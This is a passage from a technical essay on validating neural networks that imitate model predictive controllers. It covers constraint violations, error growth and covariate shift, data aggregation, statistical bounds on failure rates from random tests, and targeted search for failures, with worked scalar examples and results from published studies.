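Πnet's result is still good despite both details, but its 0.02% is not directly comparable with the 1.4% of HardNet++. The Πnet test used a linear system and a convex set, while the HardNet++ test used nonlinear dynamics and an obstacle. Πnet's projection requires convex constraints, so it could not have been applied to the HardNet++ problem in the same form.

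Grontas and colleagues compared their network with two penalty-trained ones on the same toy problem, but only in plots. With a large penalty weight, the plans stayed inside the square but had a higher objective value, and with a small one they left it. On their larger benchmarks, which are not control problems, they plotted suboptimality and worst violation for every test problem, which shows most of what an average would hide. They accepted an answer only if its violation was at most $10^{-3}$ and its suboptimality at most 5%.

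### What a usable report would contain

None of this requires new experiments, only that the tester keeps and publishes more of what the test has already produced:

- **The draw.** The sampling distribution, the number of draws, and how many of them the solver solved, proved infeasible or left undecided. The number of tests matters because even 100 tests without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3%.
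- **The reference.** The solver, its tolerance, the number of initial guesses per state, and its own largest violation.
- **The share of plans that meet every constraint**, at a stated tolerance, after running the inputs through the model again.
- **The size of the violations**, separately for each type of constraint, in physical units and relative to the limit. *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* averages over the infeasible answers only, so the many answers without a violation can't dilute the figure. The maximum belongs next to it.
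- **The cost gap with its sign**, absolute and relative, for the feasible plans alone. The median, the 95th percentile and the maximum say more than a mean.
- **The worst starting states themselves**, so that somebody else can run the solver on them again and find out whether the network or the reference was at fault.

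## Why can a controller with small errors still break the constraints later?

A neural controller chooses thousands of inputs in operation, and each one affects the later states, so a small error can grow or fade. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), a network's motor torque differed from the solver's by only 0.093% on average, yet about 700 of 35,000 simulated closed-loop runs failed the validation test.

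### Three different claims

The statement that a neural controller "satisfies the constraints" can mean any of these:

- The plan meets the constraints. Every predicted input and state is within its limits, and the last state lies in the terminal set if there is one.
- The next state is feasible. After the first input, at least one plan still exists that meets every constraint.
- The system stays within its limits for ever.

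If the model is exact and the problem has a suitable terminal set, a plan that meets every constraint leads to a feasible next state, by the shifted-plan argument. Without a terminal set, the next state may be infeasible, as in the example of the cart rolling towards a wall.

A feasible next state doesn't guarantee that the states after it will be feasible either. The shifted plan exists, but the network computes a new plan instead, which may be worse. The system stays safe if, at every state it reaches, the network's input leads to another feasible state.

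*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) states this condition for a slightly different set, the maximal control invariant set, which contains every state from which some sequence of permitted inputs keeps the system within its limits forever. In the scalar example this set equals the feasible set, $|x| \le 1$, but it is often larger. The tank problem has no plan from water levels more than 14 seconds away from the terminal set, although the pump may well be able to hold the water between 0.1 and 30 cm indefinitely. So a system that leaves the feasible set loses its guarantee, but it may still be able to stay within its limits.

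Obeying a limit at each step can even make the outcome worse. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) describes a toy driving experiment in which networks were trained to imitate a driver who brakes when a pedestrian steps onto the road. The driver hit the pedestrian in 18% of cases. A network that respected a limit on total acceleration hit the pedestrian in 31%, because it could not brake hard enough. When avoiding the pedestrian took priority over the acceleration limit, there were no collisions.

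### Why optimal plans touch the limits

In a convex problem, deleting a constraint that the solution doesn't touch leaves the solution unchanged, so wherever the constraints matter, the solver's plan lies on at least one of them. The shortest path around an obstacle touches its edge, and the fastest way to swing up a pendulum uses full motor power nearly all the time.

When the optimal plan lies on a constraint boundary, an error in one direction slightly worsens performance, and an error in the other violates the constraint. If errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, a plan that touches one limit breaks it half the time, and a plan that touches ten breaks at least one of them 99.9% of the time. Under these assumptions, better training makes the violations smaller but doesn't reduce how often they happen.

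Simple input limits are easy to enforce by clipping the network's output, so with a 24 V limit, 24.1 V becomes 24 V. But an input that falls short of a limit can be just as dangerous. In the scalar example, only $u = -1$ keeps the next state feasible at $x = 1$, and only inputs between $-1$ and $-0.99$ do so at $x = 0.995$. A network that outputs $-0.98$ at $x = 0.995$ respects the input limit but sends the system to 1.01, from which no controller can bring it back.

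### The escape in the scalar example

Take the system $x^+ = 2x + u$ again, and let the cost be the sum of the squared states, with no charge for the input. The solver then cancels as much of the state as it can:

$$u = -\mathrm{clip}(2x), \qquad \mathrm{clip}(a) = \max(-1, \min(1, a)).$$

From $|x| \le 0.5$ this takes the state to zero in one step. From further out, the solver pushes back with full force.

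Suppose a network reproduces this law perfectly except that its output stops at $\pm 0.99$. Its error is 0.01 on the outer half of the feasible set and practically zero on the inner half. The average error is therefore about 0.005, or 0.25% of the input's range, which would look excellent in a results table.

For $x$ above 0.495 the network applies $-0.99$, which gives $x^+ - 0.99 = 2(x - 0.99)$. After $k$ steps from a start above 0.99, the state is therefore

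$$x_k = 0.99 + 2^k (x_0 - 0.99).$$

Every trajectory that starts with $|x_0| > 0.99$ escapes. From $x_0 = 1$ the states are 1.01, 1.03, 1.07, 1.15, 1.31 and 1.63. The system is infeasible after one step, but the state doesn't pass the limit of 1.5 until step 6.

| Start | First infeasible state | First state beyond 1.5 | Terminal residual of a five-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | step 6 | 0.31 |
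| 0.995 | step 2 | step 7 | 0.15 |
| 0.991 | step 4 | step 9 | 0.022 |
| 0.9901 | step 7 | step 13 | 0 |

In a five-step open-loop test from $x_0 = 1$, every input and state stays within its limits. The only nonzero constraint residual is the terminal one, 0.31, so the test would show no violation if the terminal set were left out of the problem.

The start at 0.9901 passes the test even with the terminal set. Its five-step plan meets every constraint, so the next state is feasible, but the system is infeasible from step 7 onwards. With a longer horizon, this start would fail the test, but others closer to 0.99 would still pass.

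Making the network more accurate delays the violation only a little when the state starts at the edge of the feasible set. If the network's output stops at 0.999999, the error is 10,000 times smaller, but the run from $x_0 = 1$ still breaks the limit at step 19 instead of step 6. More accuracy also shrinks the set of starting states that lead to a violation. With the original network, these states make up 1% of the feasible set, and 100 starting states drawn uniformly from that set would miss them all about 37% of the time.

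### States that the solver never visits

Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa (2026), in *SD-DPC*, give a general formula for this growth. Let two controllers start from the same state, and let their inputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state. If the next state changes by at most $L_x$ times a change in the state and $L_u$ times a change in the input, and if one controller's output changes by at most $L_\pi$ times a change in the state (such bounds are called Lipschitz constants), then after $t$ steps the two runs are at most

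$$L_u\,\varepsilon\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{t-1}), \qquad a = L_x + L_u L_\pi$$

apart. In the escape from $x_0 = 1$, both controllers hold their output constant, so $L_\pi = 0$ and $a = 2$. After five steps this gives $0.01 \times 31 = 0.31$, exactly the distance between the solver's state and the network's. With the slope of 2 that both controllers have near the origin, $a$ is 4 and the bound is 3.41, eleven times too large. The formula is safe but often very pessimistic.

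It also requires the error bound $\varepsilon$ to hold at every state that either controller reaches. A test along the solver's runs measures the error only at states the solver visits, but the network's mistakes take the system to states that the solver would have avoided. This difference between the states in training and the states in operation is called covariate shift.

Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa tested a learned controller on a point that has to move around a circular obstacle of radius 1.5. The teacher, a neural controller rather than a solver, cleared the obstacle in all 500 test scenarios. The student was a formula with twelve terms, fitted by least squares to the teacher's actions. Its error was at most 0.08 on the states the teacher visited but reached 0.35 on the states the student visited. The student entered the obstacle in 60.8% of the scenarios, at worst passing 0.8 units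 from the centre. They calculated that the teacher would have needed a clearance of at least 0.32 units to allow for an error of that size, but it had only 0.02.

An error of 0.08 was not small, because the point moves only about 0.12 per step on average. A twelve-term formula also imitates the teacher less accurately than most networks do. But when Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa trained the same twelve terms on closed-loop runs with an obstacle penalty, the point entered the obstacle in only one scenario, and barely. So the formula was good enough for the task, and fitting it to the teacher's actions caused most of the violations.

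### How fast can mistakes pile up?

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives two classic bounds, the first from an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a learner picks a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the learner's total cost may then exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\varepsilon$, because the first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can raise the cost of every step after it. For $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the extra cost is up to 10.

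If $\varepsilon$ is instead the error rate on the learner's own states, the bound is $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most harm a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over right afterwards. In the same example, $u = 1$ gives a bound of 0.1. But $u$ is small only if the expert can recover. In the scalar example, one wrong input at $x = 1$ leaves the solver with no plan, so $u$ grows with the length of the run and the advantage disappears.

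These bounds also don't carry over well to continuous inputs, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. Any action that differs from the solver's counts as an error, even 7.2801 V instead of 7.28 V. The network is therefore wrong nearly everywhere, and $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 however good the fit.

Their own results show that, for certain unstable systems, every algorithm that learns only from the expert's runs has an error in operation after $H$ steps that is at least on the order of $2^H$ times its error on the expert's states, up to a fixed ceiling. They also construct cases in which the system is stable both on its own and under the expert, yet the error of any smooth deterministic imitator grows by 5% per step. In simulations of such a system, the error in operation rose during training while the error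 on held-out expert data fell, and random inputs did better than every learned controller.

These theorems assume that the learner doesn't know the dynamics, but an engineer who imitates MPC already has a model. The engineer could, at least in principle, use it to consider only networks that keep the system stable, which Simchowitz and colleagues note avoids the problem. But a plain least-squares fit to the solver's answers doesn't use the model.

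### Collecting data where the network goes

The standard remedy for covariate shift is the data aggregation method of Ross and colleagues, known as DAgger:

1. Run the expert, record the states and its actions, and train a first network on them.
2. Run the network and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done at each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again on everything, and return to step 2.

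After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of the networks has an average loss, on the states it visits itself, close to the lowest that any single network could achieve on all the data collected. This improves on a guarantee for the expert's states, but it still bounds only an average, so it does not rule out a violation in any particular run.

A solver is a convenient expert because it can be queried as often as needed, but it can't return a solution at an infeasible state, and those are the states that a failing network visits. DAgger would therefore help little in the scalar example. About 1% of runs with uniformly drawn starts reach the dangerous edge, they leave it within a few steps, and beyond $|x| = 1$ the solver gives no control input to record. One remedy is to soften the state constraints so that the solver can still return the least bad plan. *Statistically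 Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2025) does this partly to collect data from beyond the limits.

Cao and Borrelli's racing experiment suggests that the choice of training states can matter a lot. Plain imitation broke a limit in 15% of episodes. When they followed each imitation step with several steps that pulled the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones, the figure fell to 1% with the same lap time. They attribute the gain mainly to the data collected during training, because the conditions of their theory did not hold in this task.

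Adding noise to the solver's inputs while recording its answers avoids repeated queries and gives the data examples of recovery from small deviations. *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC* uses this method to reduce covariate shift for a robot arm. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that such noise can prevent errors from growing exponentially, provided that the system is stable under the expert. That condition is hard to meet near the edge of the feasible set.

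### The average of two good answers

More training data doesn't help if the solver returns conflicting optimal inputs for similar states. Milios and colleagues give an example with the dynamics $x^+ = x^2 - u^2$ and the cost $x_0^2 + x_1^2$. Both $u = x$ and $u = -x$ take the state to zero, so both are optimal. They had the solver pick one at random for each training state and fitted a network by least squares. The network learned the average of the two, $u = 0$, which at $x = 1$ leaves the state at 1 and doubles the cost. Going from 50 to 10,000 training states did not fix this, although the network was large enough to represent either solution exactly.

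Averaging "steer left" and "steer right" sends a vehicle straight at the obstacle it should avoid. A continuous network has this problem even if the solver is consistent. Suppose the vehicle's sideways offset $y$ from the centre of the obstacle lies between $-1$ and 1, and the solver steers with $u = 1$ for $y > 0$ and $u = -1$ for $y < 0$. A network that matches the solver everywhere except on a ramp between $y = -0.01$ and $y = 0.01$ has an average error of 0.005, the same as the network in the scalar example. At $y = 0$ it outputs zero, so the vehicle drives into the obstacle.

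Milios and colleagues avoid averaging by changing the training loss. They fit a second network to the value function, which is the same whichever optimal plan the solver returns. Then they train the controller to minimise the stage cost plus the estimated value of the next state. An input halfway between two good ones has a high loss, so the controller learns to output one of them instead. In a simulated task where a robot steers around a disc, the robot was inside the disc at 861 of 50,000 time steps with plain imitation and at 108 with the new loss. In some runs, the robot started too close to the disc for any controller to avoid it. The new loss also penalises constraint violations directly, which plain imitation does not, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from avoiding averaging.

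*Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC* instead trains a network that draws one of the solver's possible answers at random. In closed loop, if the network draws "left" at one step and "right" at the next, the robot jerks back and forth, and a vehicle could still hit the obstacle. The paper addresses this by steering each draw towards the previous command.

### Imitating a time-optimal controller

Time-optimal MPC, which minimizes the time taken to reach the target, combines most of these difficulties. Its inputs tend to be bang-bang, switching between full power in one direction and full power in the other, so they are at a limit nearly all the time and jump at the switching points. De Baecke and colleagues imitated such a controller for a Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a motor-driven rotating arm. The controller has to swing the pendulum upright within a plan of 60 steps of 30 ms each and end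 exactly at the target. The solver took 114 ms on average and up to 733 ms, too long to run at every step.

Slow solves also mean that training data takes a long time to generate, and DAgger runs many solves on states that the network already handles well. De Baecke and colleagues therefore added a network output that estimates the time left to reach the target. On a good run, this estimate falls by 0.03 seconds per step. If it stalls or jumps, something has probably gone wrong, so they query the solver mainly around those states. This matched DAgger's failure rate with less than half the training data and about a third of the time. The full training still took 1,441 rounds and nearly 1.2 million data points.

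They then ran the network and the solver from the same 1,000 random starts in simulation and counted a run as successful if the pendulum reached the target within 3.6 seconds:

| Result | Share of starts |
|---|---|
| Both succeed | 91.5% |
| Only the network succeeds | 4.2% |
| Only the solver succeeds | 4.3% |

The network and the solver succeed at almost the same rate, 95.7% and 95.8%, but they fail from different starting points. In 43 of the 1,000 runs, the network failed where the solver would have succeeded. The network also took longer to arrive, with a median of 1.62 seconds against the solver's 1.35. In some runs it was faster, so the solver's plans were not always the quickest.

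This is a strong result for such a hard problem, especially since the network can run at about 1 kHz on a graphics processor, while the solver runs reliably at only 1.36 Hz. But it is evidence about reaching the target and only indirectly about constraints, because a run could fail just by being late. The result also doesn't describe the network alone, since a filter after it shifts any unsafe control input to the nearest safe one.

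### When errors fade

In many systems small errors do stay small. Zhang and colleagues call a system incrementally stable if two runs with different starts and inputs satisfy

$$\|x_t - x_t'\| \le C\rho^{t-1}\|x_1 - x_1'\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{t-1-k}\|u_k - u_k'\|$$

for some $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The effect of each input error shrinks by the factor $\rho$ per step. If the runs start together and their inputs never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, they stay within $C\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$ of each other for ever. For $x^+ = 0.5x + u$ and input errors of 0.01, that is 0.02, after ten steps or ten million.

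A feedback controller reacts to the deviation, however, and a bad reaction can make a stable system unstable. The system and the network must therefore contract together. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if they do, the extra cost in operation is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, however long the run. For systems that are stable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues show that the controller can instead apply several planned inputs in a row before measuring the state again. The network then has fewer chances to react badly, but it also responds later to disturbances. Neither approach helps at the edge in the scalar example, because the errors double at every step with or without feedback.

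Slack in the constraints can absorb errors even there. From every start with $|x| < 0.99$, the imperfect network takes the state to exactly zero. At $x = 0.9$, for instance, any input between $-1$ and $-0.8$ keeps the next state feasible, and the network's input of $-0.99$ is inside that range. The network is therefore safe to use if the system is guaranteed to start with $|x| < 0.99$.

Yu and colleagues prove a general version. If the current state is feasible for a problem with stricter limits, and every input in the network's plan is within a fixed bound of the solver's, then the current input and the next state meet the real limits. Extending this guarantee to the whole run requires each new state to be feasible for the stricter problem too. The bound applies to the largest error, which can be large even when the average is small. The network in the scalar example and the one with the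 steering ramp both have an average error of 0.005. The largest error is 0.01 in the scalar example, which a small margin covers, but 1 with the steering ramp, which is half the steering range.

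## How much does a test on random initial states prove?

The imperfect network in the scalar example fails from 1% of uniformly drawn starts, so 100 independent draws miss every failure with probability $0.99^{100}$, about 37%. With 300 draws, the probability falls to about 5%. The calculation uses only the failure rate and the number of draws, so it applies to any system. It can also be reversed to get an upper bound on the failure rate from a test result.

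### What a clean test rules out

Let $q$ be the probability that a run from a random starting state fails. If the runs are independent, $n$ of them all succeed with probability $(1-q)^n$. The tester chooses a small number $\delta$ and rules out every failure rate at which a clean test would have had a probability below $\delta$. The largest rate that remains satisfies $(1-q)^n = \delta$, so

$$q_{\max} = 1 - \delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

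For $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives an upper bound of 2.95% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. The confidence level describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were above 2.95%, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. This doesn't mean that this particular network has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 2.95%, because that probability would also depend on the usual failure rates of such networks.

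| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed at 95% | Clean runs needed at 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| 0.0001% | 3.0 million | 13.8 million |

The number of runs needed grows slowly as the required confidence rises, but quickly as the tolerated failure rate falls. It doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so a robot with twenty needs no more runs than the scalar example.

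If $k$ runs fail, the bound is the value of $q$ at which $k$ or fewer failures have probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}q^i(1-q)^{n-i} = \delta .$$

One failure in 100 runs raises the bound from 2.95% to 4.66%.

### The largest observed violation is not a bound

The maximum column of a results table gives the worst result among the tested runs, and worse results may be possible. By the same reasoning as above, after 100 runs, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 2.95% of runs have a larger violation than the largest observed one. The test does not show how much larger those violations can be.

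In the scalar example, the terminal residual of a five-step plan reaches 0.31 at $x = 1$, but in half of all tests with 100 uniform draws, the largest observed residual is below 0.09. Such tests are more misleading for the network with the steering ramp, which errs on only 1% of the sideways offsets. In 37% of them, the largest observed error is exactly zero, although the true maximum is half the steering range. To infer the true maximum from a sample, one has to know how fast the error can change between the sampled states. Alsmeier and colleagues use this knowledge instead of a statistical test.

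Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019) used violation levels of this kind in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*. Their network steers a simulated kite that tows a boat. The kite must stay at least 100 m up, but it pulls best close to that limit. They trained four networks on solvers with different safety margins in height, then tested each one in the same 1,388 random one-minute scenarios. For each network, they disregarded the three worst flights and took the fourth-largest violation as its level.

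| Margin given to the solver | Flights that dropped below 100 m | Height at the fourth-worst flight's lowest point | Average thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 728 | 98.32 m | 227.5 kN |
| 2 m | 8 | 99.73 m | 226.0 kN |
| 4 m | 3 | 100.32 m | 224.2 kN |
| 6 m | 1 | 101.82 m | 222.2 kN |

Disregarding the $r-1$ worst runs has a price in sample size. For a share $\varepsilon$ of worse runs and $M$ controllers tested together, Karg and colleagues prove that

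$$n \ge \frac{L + \sqrt{2L(r-1)} + (r-1)}{\varepsilon}$$

runs are enough, where $L$ is the natural logarithm of $M/\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$, $r = 4$ and $M = 4$, this comes to 1,388. The 4 m network passed: with a confidence of 99.9999%, at most 2% of its flights get lower than 100.32 m. Three flights in that very test dropped below 100 m, so the certified level is clearly not a floor.

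The test contains 555,200 time steps but counts as 1,388 trials, one per flight, because states within a flight depend on one another. The formula for a clean test assumes independent draws, so using 555,200 in it would give a bound about 400 times too small.

### One verdict per trajectory

The validation method that later work on neural controllers builds on comes from Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*. They first gave the solver stricter limits, designed so that the system stays safe and stable if every input is off by at most a tolerance $\eta$. It then remains to show that the network's errors stay within $\eta$, which they did statistically:

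1. Draw a starting state at random from the feasible set.
2. Run the network in closed loop until the system enters the terminal set, where the terminal controller can take over.
3. At every state on the way, run the solver too and compare the two inputs.
4. Give the trajectory a 1 if the error never exceeds $\eta$, and a 0 otherwise.
5. Repeat with independent starting states and compute the share of ones, $\hat\mu$.

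Giving each whole trajectory a single pass or fail result makes the results independent, because the initial states are independent. It also counts errors at the states the network itself visits, so the test doesn't miss errors caused by covariate shift.

Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the distance between the observed share $\hat\mu$ and the true probability $\mu$:

$$\mathbb P\big[|\hat\mu - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\big] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu \ge \hat\mu - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

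with confidence $1-\delta$. If this lower bound reaches the target, the network passes. If not, the tester draws more trajectories, which shrinks the square root. If the network still hasn't passed at some maximum sample size, it goes back to training.

The example is a simulated chemical reactor with two states, temperature and concentration, and a coolant flow between 0 and 2 as its input. The tolerance was 0.0051. The network learned from the solver's solutions at 1.6 million states. In the validation, 99.87% of 34,980 trajectories passed, which is just enough to conclude, with 99% confidence, that at least 99% of random initial states lead to a safe and stable run. The whole procedure, from sampling the solver to validation, took about 500 hours on a quad-core PC.

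Hertneck (2018), a student thesis with the same title, also shows a histogram of the error on 81,000 of the training states. For most of these states the error was below 0.0001, about a fiftieth of the tolerance, but on about 45 trajectories it exceeded the tolerance at some point. Reporting only the typical error would not have revealed these trajectories.

The test is stricter than it needs to be. Simulating the system until it reaches the terminal set shows whether it breaks a constraint, and requires no solver calls. Hertneck notes in the thesis that the test could check constraints, stability or performance instead of the error, and that this may make learning easier. But comparing the network with the solver also shows how much of the tolerance the network uses. If it uses little, the rest may absorb small disturbances that the simulation left out.

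### A sharper inequality

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any random quantity between 0 and 1, however much it varies, so its bound is no tighter for verdicts that are almost always 1 and vary very little. Under this bound, even a network that passed every trajectory would need 26,492 of them to meet the reactor's target. With the exact formula for tests with no failures, 459 are enough.

Yu and colleagues therefore switched to the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the verdicts. With confidence $1-\delta$,

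$$\mu \ge \hat\mu - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

They tested a network on an unstable system with two states, each limited to $\pm 2$, and one input, also limited to $\pm 2$. The tolerance was only 0.00026. Of 100,000 random trajectories, 90.951% stayed within it. They asked for a probability of at least 90% and a confidence of 99.999%:

| Trajectories | Lower bound, empirical Bernstein | Lower bound, Hoeffding |
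|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90.474% | 90.170% |
| 10,000 | 89.281% | 88.505% |
| 1,000 | 84.188% | 83.610% |

Both bounds reach the target with 100,000 trajectories, and neither does with 10,000. The gain from the sharper inequality is modest here, because a 9% failure rate means that the verdicts still vary a good deal. It would have made more of a difference for the reactor. The next table applies all the formulas to the published counts and gives upper bounds on the failure rate:

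| Test | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 100, at 95% | 13.6% | 8.7% | 2.95% |
| About 45 failures in 34,980 (reactor), at 99% | 1.0% | 0.23% | 0.18% |
| 9,049 failures in 100,000 (Yu and colleagues), at 99.999% | 9.83% | 9.53% | 9.44% |

There is little reason to use anything but the exact formula for pass-or-fail results, and any statistics package can solve it. The two inequalities are useful for quantities that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, such as a scaled cost.

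### A 9% failure rate and no violations

In a separate run, Yu and colleagues started their controller from 500,000 random feasible states. Every trajectory converged to the target without breaking a constraint. This seems to conflict with the result of another test, which about 9% of trajectories failed.

The two tests count different things. Staying within the tolerance is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The designer derives the tolerance from the worst case, in which errors at every step push in the most harmful direction and grow as fast as the dynamics allow. Most real errors do neither, and most states aren't close to a limit. Yu and colleagues also count an error in any of the five planned inputs, although the system receives only the first.

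In the scalar example, far more starts can fail the error test than lead to a violation. Suppose the prescribed tolerance is 0.005. The network's error is 0.01 on the outer half of the feasible set, so about half of all starts fail the test, but only 1% of starts lead to a violation.

Checking the constraints directly gives stronger evidence that the network satisfies them than the error test does. At the same 99.999% confidence, 500,000 trajectories without a violation limit the failure rate to 0.0023%, about 4,000 times lower than the bound from the error test. The error test's certificate allows the controller to fail from one initial state in eleven, which is too many to justify operating it.

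Yu and colleagues also report how close the runs came to the limits. The smallest distance to an input limit was 0.00028, exactly the margin by which they had tightened that limit for the solver. The network's last layer clips its output, probably at the tightened limit, so the clipping likely produces this margin. The smallest distance to a state limit was 0.0000154, which may come from a starting state that happened to lie next to the limit. Measuring the margins from the first step onwards, without the starting states, would show whether it does.

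### The distribution and the model

Every bound so far applies only to starting states drawn from the test distribution. Hertneck notes in the thesis that validation must use the same distribution as later operation, so one has to know that distribution. In the scalar example, the network that fails from 1% of uniformly distributed starting states would fail from half of them if they all lay between 0.98 and 1.

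If no state is more than $c$ times as likely in operation as in the test, the failure rate in operation is at most $c$ times the rate in the test. For starts with magnitude between 0.98 and 1, $c$ is 50, so a 1% failure rate in the test gives a bound of 50%, which is the actual rate in operation. For a mild shift with $c = 2$, a certified bound of 0.1% becomes 0.2%, which may be acceptable.

Karg and colleagues certified the 4 m kite network with uniformly distributed starting angles, wind speeds and glide ratios, then tested it on 1,388 new scenarios from each of three other distributions. Three flights violated the height limit with a long-tailed Pareto distribution, one with a normal distribution and one with a beta distribution, so the network would have passed all three tests. This is reassuring for moderate errors in the assumed distribution. But none of the alternatives concentrated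 on difficult flights, and a distribution that did could produce almost any failure rate.

A controller in service starts once, and then disturbances such as gusts or load changes move the system's state. A test of undisturbed runs from random initial states doesn't cover the states these disturbances lead to, unless those states resemble the random starts.

The bounds also hold only for the simulated system. Hertneck and colleagues and Yu and colleagues validated their networks with the same equations that their solvers use, so an error in those equations would affect the solver, the network and the test alike, and more runs would not reveal it. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* applies Hertneck's validation method to a learned model of the tool. Karg and colleagues sampled more of the real-world uncertainty. Each scenario had its own wind, its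 own unknown glide ratio and noisy measurements, from which a filter had to estimate the state. The resulting bound covers all of these, as long as their assumed distributions are correct.

### Repeated tests use up the confidence

A test at 99% confidence passes an inadequate network at most 1% of the time. But designers usually retrain a network that fails and test it again. If 50 inadequate networks in a row each have a 1% chance of passing, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them passes and is still certified at 99% confidence.

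The remedy is to divide $\delta$ by the maximum number of networks to be tested. The required number of runs grows slowly because it depends on $\delta$ only through a logarithm. Ruling out a 1% failure rate at 99% confidence takes 459 runs without a failure for a single network and 848 for each of 50. In the kite example, testing four networks instead of one raised the number of scenarios from 1,296 to 1,388. All four could share the same scenarios because Karg and colleagues had fixed the networks beforehand. When each network depends on how the last one failed, every test needs new random draws. A tester who adds the failed runs to the training data and then repeats the test on the same starting states learns almost nothing about the new network's failure rate.

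Drawing more trajectories until the network passes has the same effect on a smaller scale, since each look at the data is another chance to pass by luck. Hertneck and colleagues do not correct for this. Their conclusion probably still holds, because a network with a true failure rate of 1% would have failed on about 350 of the 34,980 trajectories instead of 45. To guard against lucky passes, Yu and colleagues test each network that passes once more on a new sample. If it fails, the verification has to start again, and each restart lowers the confidence in the result. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, a hundred restarts would lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

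Measuring several things in one test also means dividing the allowed error probability $\delta$ among them. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) bounds two averages, how often the network-based controller applies the network's proposal and how far the controller's cost differs from the solver's, and assigns half of $\delta$ to each bound. The cost difference counts as 1 for any run that either the controller or the solver fails to complete, so the average still includes difficult runs that testers might otherwise discard.

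### Small failure rates add up

With a failure rate of $q$ per start, the chance of at least one failure in $m$ independent starts is $1-(1-q)^m$. This chance reaches 63% after 100 starts if $q$ is 1%, but only after 10,000 starts if $q$ is 0.01%.

At 95% confidence, even the 500,000 clean trajectories are consistent with a failure rate of up to six in a million. At that rate, a thousand mass-produced machines that each start ten times a day would together produce a failure about every 17 days. The true rate may well be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from six in a million.

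For the kite, the bound applies to flights of one minute. If each minute were independent, a failure rate of 2% would mean a 70% chance of dropping below 100 m at least once in an hour. At the rate observed in the test, three in 1,388, the chance would still be 12%. Successive minutes are not independent, so these figures are rough, but a one-minute guarantee clearly doesn't extend to a flight of several hours. Hertneck and colleagues avoid this problem by running each trajectory until it reaches the terminal set, where the proof for the terminal controller applies as long as nothing pushes the system out again.

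### Searching for failures

Random testing becomes impractical when failures are rare and each run is expensive. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car maker that needs its cars to have fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. Showing that the cars meet this standard would take at least 100 million test miles.

Uesato and colleagues proposed looking for failures where they are likely. They tested two controllers trained by trial and error rather than by imitating MPC. One drove a simulated racing car, and the other had to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet. The humanoid fell in only about one of 110,000 random runs, too rarely for anyone to learn what its falls have in common. But earlier versions of the same controller, saved during training, had fallen often. They trained a second network on those failures to predict the risk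 of failure from a starting state. Then they drew many random starts, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the controller failed.

| Typical number of runs to find one failure | Random starts | Riskiest predicted starts |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

Tests on random initial states can be badly misleading. The humanoid had trained for 300,000 runs, and a tenth as many test runs from random initial states would most likely have shown no falls.

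For a network that imitates MPC, the designer can often search for violations more directly, because they have a model of the system and can compute how the result of a run changes with its starting state. The constraint residual is a poor choice of quantity to maximize. It is zero for every safe run, and so on 99% of the feasible set in the scalar example, where it can't be used to decide where to look next. The largest value of $|x|$ during the run works much better. From any start with $|x|$ below 0.99, it equals the starting $|x|$, so the search moves outwards step by step and soon reaches the states from which the system escapes.

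A tester without a usable model can learn one. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) fits a neural network to recorded runs, condenses it into a formula, and then solves an optimal control problem that steers the formula's predictions towards a violation. The tester still has to confirm the violation on the actual system, since it may only be an error in the formula. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech and Lahijanian (2024) searched for runs in which a neural controller fails to steer a car around obstacles, and needed fewer tests than by trying random inputs.

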